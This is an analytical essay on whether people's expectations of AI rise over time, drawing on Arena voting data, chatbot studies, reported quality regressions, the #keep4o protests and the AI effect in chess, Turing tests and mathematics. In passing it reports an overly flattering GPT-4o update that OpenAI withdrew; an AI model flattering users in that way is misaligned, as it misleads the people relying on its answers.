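Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter codes that appeared over at least a month. These were 6% of all codes but accounted for 29% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models. When they compared each code only with itself, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter test, they compared votes by the same voter on the same two models more than a month apart. Only 1,292 voters had such votes. Their rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, with a wide margin of error.

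Voting itself might make people stricter by giving them practice at finding flaws. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad." But returning voters still became harsher by 1.50 points a month even when the number of earlier votes was held constant, so practice on Arena probably explains only part of the change.

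Newcomers who arrived later also started out harsher, even though they had no practice on the site. Chen and colleagues took each code's first recorded vote and found that the chance of rejecting the same pair rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that a newcomer arrived. Without the August surge, the increase was 1.17 points, about three quarters of the matching trend for all votes. These people had therefore mostly become strict before they reached Arena. They may have used better AI elsewhere, or they may have been different kinds of people from those who arrived earlier.

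Each test covers a weakness in the other. A change in who visits Arena could make newcomers harsher, but it would not make returning voters harsher than they used to be. Returning voters could also become harsher through practice, which newcomers have not had. An alternative explanation would therefore need at least two causes, or a single cause that affects both groups, such as harder prompts.

Both tests depend on voter codes, which come from network addresses. People in the same household or office can share an address, so some "returning voters" are really different people. Addresses also change, so some "newcomers" have voted before, and these mislabeled newcomers would have been more common in 2024 than in 2023. This second error probably has a small effect. Even if every newcomer in August 2024 had been an experienced voter, experience would account for roughly 2.6 of the 11.6 points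 by which they judged more harshly than newcomers in May 2023.

People also choose whether to vote. If satisfied visitors gradually stopped voting while annoyed ones continued, the recorded verdicts would become harsher even if nobody's opinion had changed. The log contains only completed votes, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether this happened. They also cannot say how far standards moved among the general public, since people who visit a website to compare AI models probably follow new releases more closely than most.

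### After meeting a strong model

Arena assigns models to voters, so Chen and colleagues could check whether seeing a strong model made voters harsher on their next vote. They found that it did not. For each extra 100 rating points of the better model in the previous contest, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they compared each person's votes only with that person's other votes, the change was −0.25 percentage points, so voters were very slightly milder after seeing a strong model.

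This fits a slow-moving adaptation level, and Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many answers that level would have to reflect. From month to month, rejections rose by 7.3 points for each 100-point rise in the average rating of Arena's models. Suppose better models caused the whole increase, and a voter's adaptation level is a plain average of the answers they have seen. One encounter with a model rated 100 points higher would then add 7.3 points divided by the number of answers in the average. The first estimate allows an effect of at most about 0.07 points, so the average would have to cover more than 100 answers. That is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT every day, but a plain average cannot explain why voters in the second estimate became more lenient.

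Rejections of frozen pairs also showed no clear pattern when new top models arrived. They rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared on Arena in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when an improved GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024. They also rose in most months when no new top model arrived. This could be because people adjust slowly to AI they use elsewhere, or because something other than better models was making them stricter.

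### A quit-smoking chatbot before and after ChatGPT

*The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions With a Motivational Interviewing Chatbot* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring exposure. The researchers had built MIBot, a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. MIBot asks smokers scripted questions, such as what they like most about smoking. After each reply, a language model writes a short reflection on what the person said, and MIBot asks whether the reflection made sense.

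On 18 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, 143 smokers talked to MIBot. The researchers had recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. On 16 May 2023, 129 other smokers from Prolific talked to the same version of MIBot. When surveyed a week later, 64% of the second group said they had used ChatGPT.

Average satisfaction fell from 0.74 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = .001). The score is the average of three measures:

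- a questionnaire about how empathetic the chatbot seemed
- a computer's rating of how positive the three words were that each person chose to describe it
- whether the person avoided suggesting any improvements

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to empathy, the only one of the score's three equally weighted parts with a statistically significant change. But empathy fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, which accounts for less than 0.02 of the 0.08-point drop. The positivity of the three words accounts for another 0.01, so most of the drop must come from more people suggesting improvements. Judging by the averages, their share rose from roughly a third to a half. However, the paper's figures for this measure vary more than yes-or-no answers could, so it is unclear exactly how the researchers coded it.

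The result therefore looks more like a change in what people expected of a chatbot than a drop in how warm it seemed to them. MIBot also seems to have worked about as well for the second group as for the first. A week after the conversation, people's confidence that they could quit had risen by 0.86 points on a ten-point scale in the first group and by 0.60 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' replies to the chatbot were about the same length.

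If using ChatGPT had made people stricter, those who used it most should have been the least satisfied. Zhu and colleagues gave everyone in the second group a familiarity score based on how long ago they had started using ChatGPT, how often they used it, and how long their sessions lasted. The score's correlation with satisfaction was −0.17, in the expected direction but not statistically significant. People with higher scores were slightly more likely to suggest improvements, and this correlation (0.19) was significant.

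The lack of a clear link between ChatGPT use and ratings is weak evidence against an effect. With only 129 people, the measured correlation of −0.17 is compatible with anything from no relationship to one of about −0.33. Heavy ChatGPT users also wrote longer replies, which gave MIBot more information to respond to, so better conversations may have partly hidden any higher standards. People could also have raised their expectations without using ChatGPT, since only 12 of the 129 had never heard of it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect a general shift in what people expect from chatbots.

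The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to ChatGPT. The second group was older, averaging 32.8 years instead of 29.2, and fewer of its members had recently tried to quit smoking (36% instead of 48%). Either difference could affect how much someone enjoys talking to a quit-smoking chatbot. Because the study used one chatbot at only two dates, anything else that changed between those dates could also explain the result. The study is useful mainly because the change was in the same direction as in the Arena study, with a very different kind of chatbot and people who had not come to compare AI models.

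### Votes since 2024

Chen and colleagues' data end in August 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication yet. Later Arena figures show voters across the site rejecting both answers less often. The talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) covers only Arena contests between the top 25 models of the time. Voters rejected both answers in about 17–20% of these contests before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, and to about 9% by early 2026.

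Voters' standards may still have been rising. The top 25 models kept changing, so a fall means only that the models improved faster than standards rose, if standards rose at all. In the period Chen and colleagues studied, the models had improved about as fast as standards rose.

The rate fell unevenly. For software prompts from experts, it dropped from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell much less for creative writing, and for expert prompts about medicine, finance and law. For expert prompts about maths and physics, it rose to a peak around the end of 2024 before dropping sharply. Gostev thinks such rises come from changing expectations and harder prompts rather than worse models, but these figures can't show how much each of the three contributed.

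A replication would need newer votes on pairs of models that stayed the same. LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with "both are bad" votes. The release also includes the text missing from the earlier log, which researchers could use to compare verdicts on nearly identical prompts. If "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs kept rising at the earlier rate, they would have gone up by about 5 or 6 points over those months.

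However, Arena introduced a new website on 27 May, in the middle of the period. It let people continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that were given the previous winner's answer. About 30% of the votes came from these continued conversations, so a fair comparison would have to use only the first vote in each conversation. Arena also published graphs of models' ratings over time, but these cannot show whether voters had become harsher overall, because Arena fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measures every other model relative to it.

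## When users say a new version is worse, what has changed?

In the best-documented complaints since 2023, the product had changed. Sometimes a fault had made its answers worse, and sometimes a new version behaved differently from the one people were used to. Arena voters also grew harsher towards models that stayed the same, so rising standards may add to such complaints, though how much is unknown.

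People who call a new release worse are usually comparing it with the version they were used to. Arena hides the models' names, but ChatGPT subscribers often know that the model has changed and remember the old one, perhaps too fondly. The model may have got worse, or users may have become stricter or started asking for harder things. The new model may also be good but different from the one they had learned to use.

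### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023 many ChatGPT enthusiasts were sure that GPT-4 had got worse, though OpenAI had denied degrading it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the enthusiasts right. The researchers gave the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In one test, reported in a later version of the paper, the model had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what a coin toss would achieve. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

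The prompt told the models to think step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, writing 638 characters on average, but in June it usually gave only a one-word answer. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. About three quarters of the gap seen with the instruction therefore came from the June version no longer following it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model's capabilities come mostly from its long and expensive initial training. Companies then adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress an ability. In the coding test, the June version added explanatory text around its code. The researchers counted this as a failure because the whole answer would not run as a program,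 and they did not check whether the code itself was correct.

The original prime-number test used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Neither version was really checking for divisors. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime".

Adding non-primes to the later test did not fully answer this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had used non-primes with no small factors, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that labelled these as non-prime and every other number as prime would score about 84%, as GPT-4 did in March.

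Even so, users could have been right that GPT-4 had become less useful to them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people learn by trial and error which prompts work with a model, and that a change in its behaviour can make those prompts stop working. When that happens, it matters little to users that the model could still do the task with a different prompt.

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off. In that case, the users would have changed by looking at the answers more closely. Comparing two snapshots cannot test this, because it measures only the models. Testing it would have required users to rerate, in the summer, answers saved in March. Both explanations could also be true.

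### Faults that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic found three faults in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice. It also denied ever lowering quality because of high demand (quoted in Willison, 2025).

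The faults were intermittent. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users would have had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, a pattern easy to mistake for differences in their moods or standards.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. After about two months of complaints, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes:

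| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from "high" to "medium" | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less, which hurt the quality of code | 16 April | 20 April |

Willison (2026) notes that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. That software controls how long a model reasons, what it remembers and what instructions it gets. Users can therefore be right that a product has got worse even when the model has not changed.

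Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests and its staff's daily use did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) explains that staff were using different builds of the software, that the bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort to make Claude Code faster, after tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent.

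Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. She found that Claude had started editing code sooner, after less research. Anthropic's account did not confirm everything she reported, but it described closely matching symptoms. Session files are useful evidence because they record what the model did, regardless of how strict the user has become.

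OpenAI made a smaller mistake of the same kind. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 on two settings on 10 January because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally reduced a third setting, "Extended", too, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI also made another version, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational on 22 January and then more "measured and grounded" on 10 February, both times without changing its name, so users who felt that its manner had changed that winter were right.

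These cases show that complaints can be right, but not how often they are. Companies publish a detailed explanation when they find a fault but usually publish no report when they find nothing, so complaints that came from higher standards alone would be much harder to document.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

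OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that by then it had improved the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

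That figure is weak evidence that the other 99.9% preferred the newer models. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and many people never change a default. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it let only paying users choose models from a menu. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI had repeatedly updated the GPT-4o that people wanted back, and withdrew one overly flattering update in April 2025. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT publicly confirmed this in late September. Wu adds that the newest dated snapshot OpenAI released is from November 2024, so outside researchers can no longer test the later version that many protesters were using.

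### What the protesters said

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some people had spent a long time learning its quirks and building prompts and routines around them. One said losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. Others found GPT-5 less creative or less pleasant to deal with.

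Many also resented having no choice. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 14.9% of other posts, but the language of grief or betrayal was not significantly more common. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% mentioned rights. Lai compares this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom. The comparison is plausible, but people who write that a company forced something on them are likely to mention rights in any case.

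Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort them by content. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each of these could count towards up to two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
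| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Complaints about style, or about the lack of an equivalent replacement, suggest that GPT-5 gave people something they liked less. Complaints about losing a shared history are different, because no new model could have replaced that history, however good its answers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also records both kinds of complaint. One Japanese user cried all morning over a lost bond, while an English-speaking user found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

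### Loss aversion or a worse replacement?

Behavioural economics can help explain why people might resist even a better model. Reference dependence means people judge an option as a gain or a loss from a starting point, such as what they already have. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this idea into their prospect theory in 1979, along with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Status quo bias, which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described in 1988, is the tendency to stay with the current option even when another is at least as good.

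Suppose an old model scores 8 for warmth and 6 for accuracy, and its replacement scores 6 and 8.5. A newcomer who adds the scores prefers the replacement, by 14.5 to 14. Someone used to the old model gains 2.5 points of accuracy but loses 2 of warmth. If losses count double, the change is worth 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so this person wants the old model back. Someone used to the replacement would also object to switching, because they would gain 2 points of warmth but lose 2.5 of accuracy, for a total of 2 − 5 = −3.

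Loss aversion can therefore change which of two models a person prefers, but a higher acceptance threshold r cannot. To test whether loss aversion matters, researchers could randomly assign new users to one model or the other for several weeks, then have everyone compare unlabelled answers from both. Each group should lean towards the model it knows if loss aversion matters, whereas both groups should prefer the same model by about the same margin if that model suits people better.

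The studies of #keep4o did not include such a test, and they give stronger evidence for other explanations. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which suggests a real difference in style. Switching models also meant real work for the people in Lai's study who had built routines around GPT-4o. Someone who must rewrite dozens of prompts has a good reason to keep the old model, even without any bias.

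On the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it also removed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT, but it gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o in its announcement. If people disliked losing any familiar model equally, the other removals should have caused similar trouble. This suggests that something about GPT-4o mattered, but it had also been the default for much longer, so far more people had got used to it.

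In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

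This does not show that users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman tested the smallest GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5 itself, and they told every model to be warm, which could have hidden differences in how the models usually respond. Scores close to 9 also leave little room for one model to score higher than another. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers have not yet checked it against human experts. Two models can also be equally empathetic by a clinical standard but differ in humour, rhythm or how readily they flatter.

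Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users did not become attached to it in the same way. They say this is because few people used o4-mini for everyday conversation. That may be true, but their experiment included no human users, so it could not test what people remember.

The #keep4o posts leave little doubt that people compared GPT-5 with the model they were used to. Loss aversion may have made them judge GPT-5 more harshly, but a real change in style, the effort of switching and anger at having no choice could explain the protests even without loss aversion.

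### How ChatGPT became ordinary

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Dai and colleagues used software to find recurring topics and a language model to label the posts. Over time, people wrote less about what ChatGPT was and what it might become. Predictions about future abilities fell from 5.6% of posts in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025, and posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%. Posts about organising or searching old chats rose from 1.5% to 3.2%. The paper calls this "domestication", the process by which a strange new technology becomes part of everyday life.

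Requests for help also changed. In January 2023, 61% were for guidance or instructions on using ChatGPT, and 17% were about it not working as expected. By November 2025, the shares were 26% and 32%. Dai and colleagues conclude that users had formed firmer expectations. But part of the rise occurred because beginners' questions made up a smaller share of requests, which increased the share of every other kind. As a share of all forum posts, requests about ChatGPT not working as expected rose only from about 0.6% to 0.9%. The figures also cannot show whether people expected more or ChatGPT had more features that could go wrong.

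In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. Of that week's posts, 27.2% expressed anger about a product version, unhappiness about losing GPT-4o or control over the choice of model, or distress about missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional support or attachment, although an OpenAI study had found that less than 2% of ChatGPT messages did. Over the full three years, 6.6% of posts about companionship mentioned a recent drop in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts.

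### Why posts are a poor sample

The gap between 30.5% and 2% shows how far posts can differ from ordinary use. People post when something is new or makes them feel strongly, and rarely about routine uses such as summarising a document. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Posts about programming can fall even if just as many people use ChatGPT for it, because programmers may have stopped finding it remarkable or moved to a specialist forum.

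The forum is no better for following individuals. About four in five of its posters appear only once in the data, and about half of each day's posts come from people who have not posted before. Complaints could therefore rise because different people are posting, as with a change in the rater pool, even if nobody's standards have changed.

Posts with the #keep4o hashtag are an even more selective sample, because few people who were happy with GPT-5 would have used the hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. Those Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. These studies are useful for understanding why some people objected, but they cannot show what share of users did.

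Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to donate their ChatGPT histories, which covered almost two years per person on average. Over time, more of them came to treat ChatGPT as a companion. After GPT-4o's release, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Many users may therefore have had more to lose when GPT-5 arrived than they would have had in 2023. The donors were regular users recruited through a paid research site, so they do not represent everyone either. They could also donate a list of the answers they had rated, which would let researchers follow the same person's ratings from one release to the next.

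## Why do impressive AI results stop impressing people?

People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Some critics of AI seem to change their demands so that intelligence remains unique to humans. But a machine's success can also show that a task takes less intelligence than people had thought, and then it makes sense to change the test. People's earlier statements can help tell these cases apart, though most of the evidence is anecdotal.

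### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the effect around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is "whatever hasn't been done yet", but according to his CV, he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Larry Tesler is often misquoted as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", meaning that people call a program software once it works and reserve the name "AI" for unsolved problems. His actual sentence was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they say anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else, a definition under which no machine could ever count as intelligent.

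In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern as a regular feature of AI research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 2002 that it occurs because people tend to regard a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works.

Statements a person made before and after an AI result can help show whether that person moved the goalposts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. After a computer beat the world champion, Selmer Bringsjord argued that the true test was creating something, such as fiction. Together, these statements make it seem that critics changed their demands, but neither man necessarily changed his mind. Similarly, ratings can shift when the pool of raters changes, even if no individual rater's standards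 do.

### Chess

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might even get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding this far-fetched even at the time. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

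Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter's reason for his prediction was wrong, so anyone who had agreed with him could fairly drop chess as a test of general intelligence.

Kasparov's views of chess computers changed more than once. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recount that a reporter asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Their machine, Deep Thought, did it that November. In 1996 Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue but was amazed by its play. A year later, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he said he had seen "a new kind of intelligence" when the computer sacrificed a pawn as a human would have done. By 2010 he had changed his mind, writing in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

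Kasparov seems to have switched from judging Deep Blue by its moves to judging it by its method. He already knew in 1997 that it worked by calculation, because he wrote in an article that year that the pawn sacrifice was based strictly on the machine's calculations. He was also hardly a neutral judge, since he had lost to the computer and never got a rematch.

AI researchers had less reason to belittle Deep Blue, but Kasparov recalls that they too were dismayed by how it won. They had hoped for a machine that played with human creativity and intuition, but Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, complained that winning had become more important than science. In a remark quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010), he compared computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies to win races.

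An argument against chess as a test also predates Deep Blue. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Kasparov now makes much the same point in an interview excerpted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), where he calls chess relatively easy for machines and picking up an object extraordinarily hard.

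### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is the human. Turing argued that if people cannot tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. The questioner chatted with another participant and an AI system side by side for five minutes. Some models received a "persona" prompt to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes short, slangy messages. The table shows the share of games in which the questioner mistook the AI for the human.

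| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% |

If the questioners had only been guessing, each figure would be about 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so the questioners chose it more often than they chose the real human.

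Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is and doesn't directly measure intelligence. Critics had objected to the test long before any machine passed it, though this conclusion could look like a moved goalpost because Turing had offered the test as a very general measure of intelligence. Keith Gunderson, among others, argued in 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled, and Ned Block argued in 1981 that no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent. Anyone who agreed with them then can dismiss the 2025 result without changing position. People have moved the goalpost if they said in 2020 that passing would prove intelligence and now say it doesn't, and they should explain why they changed their minds.

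The questioners' behaviour may also reflect a change in what people regard as human. They made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the hardest thing for machines to imitate. That is plausible, but they had no questioners from earlier decades for comparison, and people may simply make small talk in any five-minute chat.

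Some people judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. This helps explain why it passed as human about as often as GPT-4o. It also suggests that people now expect an AI to be polite. However, frequent chatbot users were not consistently better or worse than others at spotting the machine.

### Mathematics in 2026

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that AI would not match the best human research papers by 2030. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The AI had to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, was publishing in 2025. It had to work without detailed guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would be the judge,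 but the comparison with 2025 papers gave him a fixed reference point.

That July, after AI models had done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet.

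Litt conceded the bet in August, before AI had strictly met the terms, because he thought it soon would. He also said that the result meant less than he had expected. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that he had assumed an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. But the models did high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the proof the one mathematical result "named, in advance" as a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

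AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis impressed many people. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. But De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They think the flood of machine-checked proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal.

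The Lean code is clearly a proof by David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) cites. Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows logically from earlier ones. Under this definition, nobody has to understand the proof.

But the demand for understanding also predates the Riemann proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published seven months before the proof, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Thurston died in 2012, so De Toffoli and Duede are giving more weight to something mathematicians already valued.

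Mathematicians' reaction to another AI proof also suggests that they object to more than machine authorship. A month earlier, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and human experts had worked through the argument. One of them called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). With the full hypothesis, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). These reactions come from different people, though, and it is too early to know whether admiration for either proof will fade.

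### Reading about AI and redefining humanity

Santoro and Monin (2023) tested a related idea in five studies with 5,111 people. They first sorted human attributes into ones people thought AI shared, such as using logic or language, and ones people saw as distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the others read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. People who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes, including morality and relationships, as more essential than those who had read about trees did, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

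This is good evidence that news about AI can change how people describe humanity, at least briefly. But the change may be small, because with about 400 people in each group, even a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would usually be statistically significant. The question was also about being human, not about whether an AI's achievement was impressive. And someone who has just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what separates us from machines", which would change their answer even if their view of human nature stayed the same.

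Writing for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who routinely use AI still feel threatened by its advances, and whether people will eventually get used to those advances and stop revising their idea of humanity. An experiment with a single article cannot answer either question.

Experiments on art come closer to measuring how impressed people are. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when its label said AI had made it. The effect was stronger among people who believed only humans can be creative, and the researchers conclude that people were defending that belief.

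The artwork was the same, so its quality cannot explain the difference. But the label also told people how it was made. A person may reasonably admire a painting more for the skill or intention behind it, just as people are more impressed by someone who walks up a mountain than by someone who takes the cable car.

Experiments in *AI induced dehumanization* found that humanlike AI can lead people to see other people as less human, so people do not always respond to AI by raising their opinion of humans.

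### Moved goalposts or bad tests?

Passing a test is weaker evidence of general intelligence when a machine without it could easily pass too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chess computer is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent one would beat the champion 90% of the time. If a narrow machine, built only for chess, would win 1% of the time, a win raises the chance of general intelligence to 91%. If a narrow machine would win half the time, a win raises it only to 17%. After Deep Blue, people had good reason to think narrow machines could win.

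Someone who only wanted to protect human status could use the same argument after every success. Writing down the test in advance makes this harder, especially if people also record why they chose it and what they will conclude if a machine passes. Hofstadter gave a reason for his prediction that Deep Blue could disprove. Litt's bet had clear terms, so readers can compare his later explanation with them.

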